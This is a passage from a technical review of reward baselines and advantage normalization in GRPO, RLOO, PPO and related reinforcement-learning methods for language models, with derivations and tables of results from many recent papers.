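This problem arises under both readings, because a learner that expected −1.125 and received −1 would also record a positive prediction error. CoRPO's threshold is a third kind of standard, which depends on neither the policy's usual reward nor the other rewards in the group. The positive advantage isn't a mistake if the aim is to maximize expected reward, since −1 is better than −2. By Williams's theorem, a fixed threshold and an independent estimate of the mean give the same average update, but they affect a particular group differently. GRPO moves probability from the worst failure to the seven milder ones, whereas CoRPO lowers the probability of all eight and shifts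 it to completions the model hasn't tried.

### When siblings share their luck

A stored expectation and a group mean can also differ because of chance events outside the policy. For example, an agent that uses software tools may fail because a tool is down. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, studied groups in which all completions face the same schedule of faults. If an outage makes all eight completions fail, their advantages are 0, whereas a stored expectation of 0.25 would give each an advantage of −0.25. Computing the mean afterwards helps here because it estimates the expected reward given this particular outage, which no prediction made beforehand could have taken into account.

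Sakib proves that sharing the schedule leaves RLOO's average update unchanged. Sharing also removes the part of the reward difference between two completions in a group that comes from unequal luck. For example, if a grader wrongly fails 10% of correct answers independently at random, 57% of groups of eight correct completions contain spurious reward differences, but none do if each error applies to the whole group.

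However, making reward comparisons less noisy doesn't always make the gradient less noisy. In a two-action example with the same error rate, sharing the randomness reduced the variance of the reward differences by 9% but more than doubled the variance of the gradient. Sakib also trained a 2-billion-parameter agent with three random seeds per design. Sharing tool faults raised its final success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points, but the experiment didn't meet the preregistered criterion for learning speed. Sharing grading errors made almost no difference to learning speed.

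### When the reward depends on the group

In that example the two readings still lead to the same average update. They no longer do when a completion's reward depends on its siblings, as it does if the grader gives a bonus for differing from them. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, split a completion's influence into two parts. Its own value is the reward it can expect for itself, and its externality is the total reward its siblings can expect given that it is in the group. They prove that the average update follows the gradient of

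own value + α × externality

with α = −1/(G − 1) for both GRPO and RLOO. If the goal is to maximize the group's average reward, α should be +1. A baseline that doesn't depend on the group, such as a running average from earlier prompts, gives α = 0.

The minus sign comes from the subtraction. A completion that raises its siblings' rewards also raises the mean that the algorithm subtracts from its own reward. Its advantage therefore increases when it lowers the others' rewards, and Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament because the RLOO advantages add up to 0. Since the other rewards now depend on the content of the judged completion, leaving out its own reward is no longer enough, and the leave-one-out mean fails even the statistical test for a prediction.

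Suppose a group has two completions of equal quality, and each earns a bonus if they differ. The two rewards are equal whether or not the completions differ, so both advantages are 0 and the bonus has no effect. In larger groups, GRPO preserves (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of a pairwise bonus, where G is the group size. This fraction is 1/3 for a group of four and 3/7 for a group of eight, and it is always less than half.

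Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer like a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and rewarded it for matching the distribution of real answers. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each completion with G times the change it makes to the group's average reward, which restores α = +1. The table shows the squared distance from the human distribution on unseen questions, which was 0.197 before training.

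| Method | α | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, unscaled | −1/(G − 1) | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE, baseline independent of the group | 0 | 0.131 | Same average update | Same average update |
| Team-GRPO | +1 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two completions per question, the model trained with GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer and was much further from human opinion than the untrained model. The baseline that worked like an ordinary expectation did far better, though it still did not account for the effect on sibling completions.

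The same thing happened in open-ended writing. On NoveltyBench, which counts distinct answers among ten samples, the untrained model scored 4.33. After training in groups of two with a reward for quality and diversity, GRPO scored 2.65 and Team-GRPO 4.56. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples. Its first answers were better on average than Team-GRPO's (9.04 against 8.51), as one would expect when quality affects training but the diversity bonus does not.

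None of this applies when a grader scores each completion separately, because the externality is then the same whatever the completion contains and drops out of the average update. For example, there is no tournament on a mathematics prompt with rewards of 0 and 1.

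## What does dividing by the standard deviation do to the error?

Even on such a prompt, original GRPO trains on the group-relative advantage divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a fraction m of the completions are correct, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). A correct completion then gets an advantage of √((1 − m)/m), and a wrong one gets −√(m/(1 − m)). For a group of eight, this gives:

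| Correct out of 8 | Standard deviation | Unscaled: correct, wrong | Scaled: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +0.50, −0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 |

If all eight rewards are equal, the standard deviation is 0. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the advantages in such a group stay at 0.

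Dividing by a positive standard deviation changes the advantage's unit but not its sign, so a completion that scored above the group mean still has a positive advantage. The unscaled 0.75 is an amount of reward, while the scaled 1.73 is a number of standard deviations of this prompt's rewards. If the grader gave 100 points for a correct answer instead of 1, the unscaled advantage would be 75 and the scaled one would still be 1.73.

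### When small differences look large

Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when rewards can take values between 0 and 1. If seven completions score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, the best completion beats the group mean by less than 0.01, yet its scaled advantage is 2.65, the same as that of the only correct answer among eight. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which describes training agents to operate computers with partial credit for unfinished tasks, turns scaling off because its rewards already lie between 0 and 1 and dividing by a small standard deviation would amplify noise in groups whose rewards are nearly equal.

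*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) gives a similar example. To encourage short answers, its reward for a correct completion falls by an amount that depends on the completion's length and on a coefficient α. Suppose all the completions are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the scaled advantage of the shortest completion is

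(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels α, so a penalty of 0.001 pushes towards short answers as hard as a penalty of 0.5, and as hard as the running example pushes towards correct ones. In the experiment, turning scaling on quickly made the answers shorter, and accuracy fell too.

### The objective behind the scaled update

With rewards of 0 and 1, we can work out exactly what scaling makes the policy maximize. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)). The average unscaled update follows ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. Dividing every advantage by the same number divides the update by it too, so the average scaled update follows

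∇p / √(p(1 − p))

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of any function of p whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). One such function is 2 arcsin √p. The slope of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²), and the slope of u = √p is 1/(2√p), so the slope of 2 arcsin √p is

2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

Unscaled updates therefore climb the average of p over the training prompts, while scaled updates climb the average of 2 arcsin √p. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit this result to Christos Thrampoulidis, Sadegh Mahdavi and Wenlong Deng. (Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO without the division.)

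Both functions increase with p, so a policy that solved every prompt would be best under either. They differ in how they weight partial progress. Raising a success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to the arcsine function, while raising one from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10, though both changes add 0.05 to p.

The arcsine function is an old tool for analysing proportions. The standard error of a success rate p estimated from n attempts is largest at p = 0.5, but the arcsine transformation makes it about 1/√n whatever p is. Scaled GRPO therefore measures progress on a prompt in units of the noise in that prompt's results.

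For a single prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, scaling changes the length of the average update but not its direction, even in a small group. Bay and Yearick show why. Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the group's correct completions, s₋ the average over its wrong ones, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then the update, averaged over the group, is

σ² (s₊ − s₋) without scaling, and σ (s₊ − s₋) with it.

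The number of correct completions determines σ, but it doesn't affect the average value of s₊ − s₋, since correct completions are a random sample of the policy's correct answers however many there are. Dividing by σ therefore changes only the weight each group gets. In the running example, the multiplier rises from 0.19 to 0.43.

### Do hard and easy prompts now count the most?

People often say that scaling favours very easy and very hard prompts. This is true only in comparison with the unscaled rule. The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95, but it multiplies a gradient that is usually small at the extremes. We can see the combined effect by adding up the absolute advantages in a group of eight:

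| Correct out of 8 | Total, unscaled | Total, scaled | Scaled ÷ unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 5.29 | 3.02 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 6.93 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |

An evenly split group has the largest total in both columns, but dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap. The total for a group with one correct answer rises from 44% to 66% of the total for an even split.

The size of the scaled update depends on both σ and the length of s₊ − s₋, which can differ between prompts. Bay and Yearick therefore go slightly too far when they describe σ as exactly the size of the update. Their calculations on real data set the length of s₊ − s₋ to 1 for every prompt, so they measure only the effect of the advantages.

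Big-Math is a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. On these problems, with very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation would raise the share of the total update due to prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share due to prompts with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%.

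Scaling adds less weight to extreme prompts when groups are small, because the advantages in a group with only wrong answers are all zero and scaling can't change them. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share from extreme prompts rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. For a prompt with p = 0.05, the average scaled update in a group of eight is 54% of what the large-group formula predicts, and reaching 95% takes a group of 69 completions. With groups of eight, scaling multiplies this prompt's weight relative to a prompt with p = 0.5 by about 1.33, compared with 2.29 in the large-group limit.

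The same simulation trained a separate one-parameter policy on each of 6,000 imaginary prompts for 150 steps, so progress on one prompt could not affect another. The average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts reached 0.99 with scaling and 0.88 without. If both rules used the same learning rate, part of this gap comes from larger updates on every prompt, because the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles each update.

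### The charge of difficulty bias

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to this reweighting, which they call a "question-level difficulty bias". They derive the gradient of the expected reward and point out that it contains no standard deviation. Their remedy, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits the division.

It also leaves out the division of each completion's loss by its number of tokens. That division reinforces short correct completions more strongly per token and penalizes long wrong ones less, so a policy can reduce the penalty for its mistakes by making them longer.

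Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on problems from the MATH dataset, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and testing it on five mathematics benchmarks. With GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, length levelled off and wrong answers were much shorter, while accuracy was similar.

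Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. We would expect removing the division by length to produce the observed change in length, whereas the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards has no such direct connection to length. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether the difficulty weighting does harm. Dr. GRPO's best-known result, 43.3% on the competition benchmark AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, is also little evidence, because it depended on the choice of model, training problems and prompt format as well.

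The mathematical argument is stronger, but "bias" here means a departure from the gradient of the average success rate. If the goal were to maximize the average of 2 arcsin √p instead, the unscaled update would be biased. Yang and colleagues also prove that scaling doesn't remove the other bias discussed earlier, the distortion in groups with mixed rewards.

### When scaling reverses the average error

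The arcsine analysis assumes that the rewards in a group are independent and equal to 0 or 1. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studies a task that breaks both assumptions. The model states the probability that an event will happen, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On average, this reward is highest for an honest forecast. All the completions in a group forecast the same event, so their rewards depend on the same outcome.

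Suppose the event happens 80% of the time, and that four completions in a group of eight say 80% while the other four say 90%. If the event happens, the bolder forecast earns −0.105 and the accurate one −0.223. If it doesn't, the bolder forecast earns −2.303 and the accurate one −1.609. The advantages of a completion that says 90% are:

| | Event happens (80% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
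|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | +0.059 | −0.347 | −0.022 |
| Scaled | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The unscaled average is negative, as it should be, because 90% is the worse forecast. It usually scores slightly better than the other forecast but occasionally scores much worse. Scaling keeps the correct sign in each group but makes the small wins and large losses equal in size. The wins are more frequent, so the average over groups becomes positive, which is the wrong sign.

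Bereket and Leskovec explain that when forecasts cluster above 50%, rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. This imbalance grows as the policy becomes more overconfident.

They first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. With scaling, the model ended up giving every category either the lowest or the highest available probability. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real gene-editing experiments to forecast whether disrupting one gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

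| Method | Simulated questions | Gene-editing data |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, scaled | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO, unscaled | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

This experiment does isolate the scaling, since the first two rows differ in nothing else. In the simulation, the result was nearly the same whether each batch was used for one update or ten, and with different amounts of clipping. Accuracy hardly changed, so a benchmark that measured only correct answers would not have shown the damage. When Bereket and Leskovec counted any forecast above 50% as a yes, all four methods were right about 75% of the time on the simulated questions and 67 or 68% on the real data.

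### The older habit of normalizing a whole batch

Dividing advantages by a standard deviation is older than GRPO. Many PPO implementations subtract the mean advantage of the whole batch and divide by the batch's standard deviation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a practical way to control the size of updates, since very large advantages make training too aggressive and tiny ones make the update vanish. It warns that the mean and standard deviation can be noisy if they are computed from a small part of the batch. GRPO kept the division but computed the mean and standard deviation separately for each prompt.

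Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch has a different effect from using a separate one for each prompt. If a batch contains the running example, with two correct completions out of eight, and a second group with four correct out of eight, the standard deviation of all 16 unscaled advantages is 0.47. Dividing by it gives correct completions an advantage of 1.60 in the first group and 1.07 in the second. The ratio is 1.5, as it was before scaling (0.75 to 0.50), whereas separate divisors would make it 1.73. Within a batch, a common divisor acts like a change in the learning rate, so it doesn't favour hard or easy prompts.

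Subtracting a mean for the whole batch is riskier because, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) points out, it can turn a positive advantage negative. For example, +0.05 becomes −0.05 if the batch mean is +0.10. In the paper's experiments with PPO, removing batch normalization left the training reward about the same and reduced overfitting, as measured on AIME 2025. Normalization had been scaling small leftover advantages up into large ones as the policy approached the best possible performance.

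Subtracting each group's own mean makes the batch mean 0, so normalizing over the batch can't change the sign of any advantage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls the combination of a group mean and a batch-wide standard deviation "two-step normalization". Mistral used it to train its first reasoning model (*Magistral*, 2025).

### Scaling as an adaptive step size

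*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason based on curvature for why a separate divisor for each prompt should help. Curvature is how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move. A common rule in optimization is to take shorter steps where the curvature is high, because a long step could overshoot, and longer steps where it is low.

Ge and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each prompt has exactly one correct answer and the log-odds between answers are linear in the parameters. They show that in a neighbourhood of the current parameters, the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by the standard deviation matches that limit. A prompt with p near 0 or 1 gets a longer step because its success rate changes slowly there. At the current parameters themselves, the curvature is at most a constant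 times p(1 − p), which suggests dividing by the variance, but a step also has to be safe in the region it crosses.

If prompts don't interfere with one another, this gives scaled GRPO a better guarantee of convergence whenever the average standard deviation during training is below 0.4, as it was in their runs. However, the guarantee compares upper bounds on how long each method can take to converge, and it assumes exact gradients and known success rates. Scaled and unscaled training made the same progress for the first 100 steps, even though the average standard deviation was already below 0.4.

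Ge and colleagues tested three divisors on two models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, using groups of eight and three random seeds. They trained the smaller model on GSM8K and the larger one on MATH. All the methods used the same learning rate, and for the smaller model it was the one that worked best without scaling. Final accuracy was:

| Divisor | 1.5B, GSM8K easy | 1.5B, GSM8K hard | 1.5B, MATH level 2 | 7B, MATH training problems |
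|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% | 85.9% |
| The batch's standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% | 85.4% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% | 86.1% |

With the small model, scaling each prompt separately beat no scaling by 2.1 to 4.2 points, roughly two to four times the variation between seeds. With the larger model, the differences were within that variation. In a separate 7-billion-parameter run on harder problems, scaling scored about 6 points higher on a competition benchmark, but that run used only one seed.

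Ge and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained so little because it solved 68% of its training problems at the start, so few groups had mixed rewards, and those that did had similar success rates. In addition, the scaling factor in a mixed group of eight is always between 2 and 3, so scaling can change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about 1.5. The part of the factor that all prompts share makes little difference, because the AdamW optimizer largely compensates for a constant change in gradient size.

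Their own variant, IS-GRPO, did best on the larger model, with 87.1%. It keeps a running estimate of each prompt's standard deviation, chooses prompts in proportion to it, and then scales the advantages as GRPO does. This sampling multiplies a prompt's influence by √(p(1 − p)) and the scaling divides it by the same amount, so in theory they cancel and the average update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. IS-GRPO beat unscaled training by only one point, but that gain came from using fewer samples on solved prompts, not from the arcsine objective.

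### Larger comparisons

Other teams have compared the divisors directly, mostly on mathematics. In *Magistral*, Mistral reports no significant difference among dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by each minibatch's, and not dividing at all.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the same three-way comparison on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 16 completions for each of 48 prompts. They fitted a curve to each training run to separate its speed from the accuracy at which it would level off. The three options performed similarly, and Khatri and colleagues chose the batch-wide divisor, which they considered theoretically sound and "marginally better". In the wider study, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they found that choices about normalization mainly affect how efficiently a run uses compute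 and hardly change the accuracy at which it levels off.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, found larger differences with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. When they subtracted the group mean and varied only the divisor, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. But in a second experiment that normalized over the whole batch, removing the division made training on easy problems more stable and improved accuracy. The model soon answered nearly all of those problems correctly, so the batch's standard deviation became very small, and dividing by it made the advantages very large. On hard problems, removing the division made little difference.

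The evidence for dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation is mixed. Doing so helped one small model, made little difference in the two largest comparisons, and did worse than a batch-wide divisor in the experiments with Qwen3. Small effects are plausible when rewards are 0 or 1, because groups of 8 or 16 limit how much scaling can change the balance between prompts, to a factor of about 2.1 in a group of 16. None of these comparisons tested forecasts of uncertain events, where the choice of divisor mattered far more.

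### Is a scaled error still a prediction error?

Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch changes only the units of the error, like measuring a distance in feet instead of metres. Every advantage in the batch changes by the same factor, so an error twice as large as another remains twice as large.

A separate divisor for each prompt changes the error more. The 1.73 in the running example is no longer the reward minus the expected reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the scaled advantage is still a prediction error, but on a nonlinear scale. We can recover the original error because the square of 1.73 is 3, which is the ratio of wrong to correct completions, so the group mean was 0.25 and the error 0.75. Larger errors stay larger after scaling, but not in proportion. An error of 0.875 counts 2.65 times as much as an error of 0.5, instead of 1.75 times.

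When rewards can take other values, we can't recover the error from the scaled advantage alone. An advantage of 2.65 could come from a reward 0.875 above the mean, or from one less than 0.01 above it, as in the group with seven scores of 0.50 and one of 0.51. At a learning rate of 0.1, a Rescorla–Wagner learner that expected that group's mean, 0.50125, and then received 0.51 should raise its expectation by 0.0009. Using the scaled error would raise its expectation to 0.77, which is higher than any reward in the group.

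Rescaling an error doesn't necessarily stop it from being a reward prediction error, since dopamine neurons also appear to adapt their responses to the range of rewards on offer. But a prediction error should at least be positive on average for an action that does better than expected, and negative for one that does worse. In the forecasting example, the scaled advantage of saying 90% averages +0.6, even though that forecast earns less than the policy's average. The unscaled advantage is −0.022, which has the right sign, so only the unscaled one can be called a reward prediction error in that example.

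## Does a more accurate value estimate make training better?

Changing the baseline is a more direct test than changing the divisor, because the divisor just scales the advantage, while the baseline might be a prediction. If the group mean works because it estimates the prompt's value, a more accurate estimate should improve training. If it works only by reducing variance, a more accurate estimate should help only as much as it reduces noise in the gradient, and two baselines that leave the same amount of noise should train equally well.

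A formula from Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, limits how much accuracy could help. For a baseline b that doesn't depend on the judged completion, the average squared advantage is

variance of the reward + (b − V(x))²

No estimate of V(x) can remove the first term. The second term is the squared error of the estimate. In RLOO, knowing V(x) exactly would remove half of the total in a group of two, but only an eighth in a group of eight. Both expectations therefore imply small gains at the usual group sizes. Most experiments can't distinguish the two expectations, because a more accurate estimate usually also makes the gradient less noisy.

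### Borrowing from other prompts

In their 2024 experiments with learned reward models, Ahmadian and colleagues used two baselines, a moving average of all rewards so far and the leave-one-out mean. They call the leave-one-out mean "a much more effective baseline". But RLOO also draws several completions of each prompt and averages their gradients, so it may do better partly because it uses more data per update.

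The overall average is sometimes a more accurate estimate than the leave-one-out mean. Suppose the success rates of the training prompts average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Using 0.5 for every prompt gives a mean squared error of 0.09. The error of the leave-one-out mean is 0.16/(G − 1), which is 0.16 for a group of two completions, 0.053 for a group of four and 0.023 for a group of eight. In this example, the overall average is more accurate only for groups of two.

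Zeng and colleagues combine the two estimates:

b = (1 − λ) × leave-one-out mean + λ × average reward on the other prompts

The weight λ (unrelated to the λ in GAE) is close to v/(v + s), where v is the mean squared error of the leave-one-out mean and s is the variance of the true values across prompts. Statisticians call this method shrinkage. Stein and James showed in the 1950s and 1960s that when we estimate three or more means at once, pulling the estimates towards a common point can reduce their total error.

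With the prompts assumed above and groups of eight, λ is about 0.2. In the running example, the baseline rises from 0.14 to 0.21 for a correct completion and from 0.29 to 0.33 for a wrong one. If all eight completions were wrong, each would get an advantage of −0.1, where RLOO would give 0. The baseline doesn't use the reward of the completion being judged, so the gradient is still unbiased even though the estimate of V(x) is biased.

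Zeng and colleagues checked the estimates on Qwen3-4B-Base by sampling 128 completions per prompt. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by 39%, 25% and 13% with two, four and eight completions. It also brought the gradient closer to a reference gradient computed from 256 completions per prompt, reducing the squared distance by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7%. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with five random seeds. Final accuracy was:

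| Baseline | 2 completions | 4 completions | 8 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other prompts | 54.2% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Leave-one-out mean | 54.5% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| Shrinkage | 55.2% | 57.3% | 58.9% |

This is the cleanest of the comparisons because only the baseline changes. The most accurate estimate did best throughout, though its 0.6-point lead with eight completions is within the variation between seeds. The gains were larger on logic puzzles with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 20.3% to 25.7% when the puzzles were of similar difficulty, and from 31.1% to 34.3% when very easy and very hard ones were mixed, which makes other prompts a poorer guide to a prompt's value. These results fit both expectations, since the gradient also became less noisy.

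### Storing an estimate for each prompt

Another way to improve the estimate is to use earlier results on the same prompt. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running success rate for every prompt and sample only one completion per prompt at each step. Their method, SPO, starts each estimate from eight completions by the untrained policy. After every new reward, it gives earlier results less weight, especially if the policy has changed a lot since the prompt was last sampled.

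If two of the initial eight completions are correct, the stored estimate is 0.25. If the next completion is correct, its advantage before scaling is +0.75. The estimate then moves an eighth of the way towards 1, to 0.34, under the heaviest discount SPO allows. This update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a variable learning rate, so the stored number is a prediction even in the psychological sense.

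Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. At each step, GRPO used eight completions for each of 256 prompts, and SPO used one completion for each of 2,048. On five competition benchmarks, the accuracy of a single answer was 56.0% with SPO and 55.7% with GRPO. Taking the most common of 32 answers raised accuracy to 63.8% with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. SPO differs from GRPO in more than its baseline, because it also normalizes over the whole batch, uses more prompts per step and samples uncertain prompts more often.

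Xu and Ding's ablation gives better evidence about accuracy. When they removed the stored estimates, results on AIME 2025 became much worse, even though batch normalization still subtracted an overall average. Starting without the eight initial completions caused an early dip from which the model never fully recovered. A baseline that reflected each prompt's difficulty clearly helped, but SPO nearly tied with GRPO on single answers, so there is little evidence that storing the estimate is better than recomputing it each time.

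### One mean for several strategies

A group mean can also be a poor value estimate when the completions in the group start from different text. In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) had the model write several solution strategies for each problem, then sampled eight completions under each of four strategies. On one problem, the success rates under the four strategies ranged from 0 to 0.75. Because each completion starts from text that includes its strategy, the relevant value is the success rate under that strategy. GRPO instead subtracts one mean from all 32 rewards.

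They moved each strategy's baseline by a fraction of that strategy's offset, which is its mean reward minus the group mean. Suppose four of the completions in the running example use algebra, two of them correctly, and the other four guess and fail. The group mean is 0.25 and the offsets are +0.25 and −0.25. Moving 30% of the way towards each strategy's mean gives baselines of 0.325 for algebra and 0.175 for guessing. Moving 30% in the opposite direction swaps the two baselines.

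If accuracy were what mattered, moving towards the strategy's mean should help and moving away should hurt. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base, single answer | Qwen3-8B-Base, any of 16 correct | Olmo3-7B-Base, single answer | Olmo3-7B-Base, any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without strategies | 23.5% | 52.0% | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Strategies, one shared mean | 22.3% | 50.0% | 29.0% | 55.3% |
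| Baseline moved towards strategy mean | 22.9% | 51.2% | 28.8% | 56.7% |
| Baseline moved away from it | 23.3% | 53.7% | 29.2% | 57.9% |

Shifting the value estimate away from the strategy mean did slightly better than shifting it towards the mean, although it made the estimate less accurate. The gains disappeared when Zhou, Liu and Chen broke the link between strategies and their offsets, so the offsets carry useful information, but apparently they don't help by improving a prediction. Results from larger shifts better support the idea that a more accurate estimate improves training. With a 70% shift on Qwen3-8B-Base, single-answer accuracy was 22.9% when shifting towards the strategy mean and 21.5% when shifting away from it.

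Two things limit what we can infer. A strategy's mean comes from only eight rewards, with a standard error of up to 0.18, so moving the value estimate towards it also adds noise. Ordinary GRPO also matched or beat every strategy-based method on single answers, so all the methods being compared use a way of sampling that itself lowered accuracy somewhat.

### Group averages against learned critics

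A learned critic can pool information across prompts and across earlier training steps, so in principle it could be more accurate than any group mean. Chen and colleagues, who extended group averages to general reinforcement learning, compared theirs with PPO's critic on four standard control tasks. They averaged the returns of all runs at the same time step. On two of the tasks, final rewards were:

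| Runs in parallel | HalfCheetah, group average | HalfCheetah, PPO | LunarLander, group average | LunarLander, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,032 | 1,346 | 74 | 118 |
| 32 | 1,941 | 1,142 | 170 | 158 |
| 128 | 2,774 | 1,517 | 257 | 201 |

The group average did worse than PPO when it was noisy and better when it was accurate. However, every experiment lasted 200 iterations, so larger groups also meant more data, and only PPO bootstrapped. Chen and colleagues kept PPO's usual settings for both methods. They also tried averaging only over similar states and found that the categories could be too fine as well as too coarse. At the finest, each category contains a single return, so every advantage is 0, as in a group of one.

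Critics for language models can fail. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 to give less biased answers. GRPO with groups of four beat PPO on every benchmark. PPO's critic had barely learned, with its loss falling only from 0.251 to 0.213.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, showed how much repairing the critic can matter for long reasoning. PPO usually starts the critic as a copy of the reward model, which learned to score finished answers and gives unfinished ones low scores. VAPO first trains the critic on complete outcomes for 50 steps while the policy stays fixed. It goes on training it without bootstrapping, and lets the policy bootstrap less on longer completions. With Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on AIME 2024 was:

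| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO, unmodified | 5% |
| GRPO | 47% |
| DAPO | 50% |
| VAPO | 60% |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11% |
| VAPO without separate bootstrapping for critic and policy | 33% |
| VAPO without adjusting bootstrapping to length | 45% |

Training failed with a bad critic, and a repaired critic beat both group-based methods. But VAPO made seven changes to PPO, and some are unrelated to value estimates. Removing an extra loss that trains the model to imitate correct answers lowered the score by 6 points, and restoring PPO's usual clipping lowered it by 14. Yue and colleagues did not test VAPO's other changes with a group mean in place of the critic. FIPO, which has no critic, later reached 58% with the same base model.

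### The balance in 2026

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, supply the comparison that earlier work lacked. They gave PPO and GRPO the same policy objective and the same number of completions per update, and varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task over more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew:

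| Task | PPO with heavy bootstrapping | PPO with light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | No PPO lead from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | No PPO lead from 256 |
| Computer terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-4B | Not tested | Tied at 2,048 |

They explain the pattern by the direction of the gradient. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a method's average gradient and the true one, and ν its noise relative to the size of that average. With B completions per update, the expected cosine is about

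c / √(1 + ν/B)

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 64 completions, the cosines are 0.50 for PPO and 0.37 for GRPO, so the critic helps. With 4,096, they are 0.79 and 0.95, because more data averages out noise but doesn't remove the error that bootstrapping from an imperfect critic adds to the direction.

An inaccurate critic therefore harms training in a way that an inaccurate group mean does not. The comparison also favours PPO in one respect, because the critics received information hidden from the policy, which in mathematics was the reference answer and a solution. A critic also gives different tokens different credit, so a better result for PPO isn't necessarily due to a better estimate of the prompt's value. The terminal experiments used only one training seed. Wei and colleagues conclude that critics are worth using on small compute budgets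 and that the benefit shrinks as budgets grow.

Training without a critic is still more common than training with one. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes the group baseline as the standard recipe for reasoning models, but also notes a "counter-current" of work that repairs critics instead of removing them. According to *S3AC* (2026), two methods from 2026 use PPO to train large mixture-of-experts models on one completion per prompt, so they have no group mean to use.

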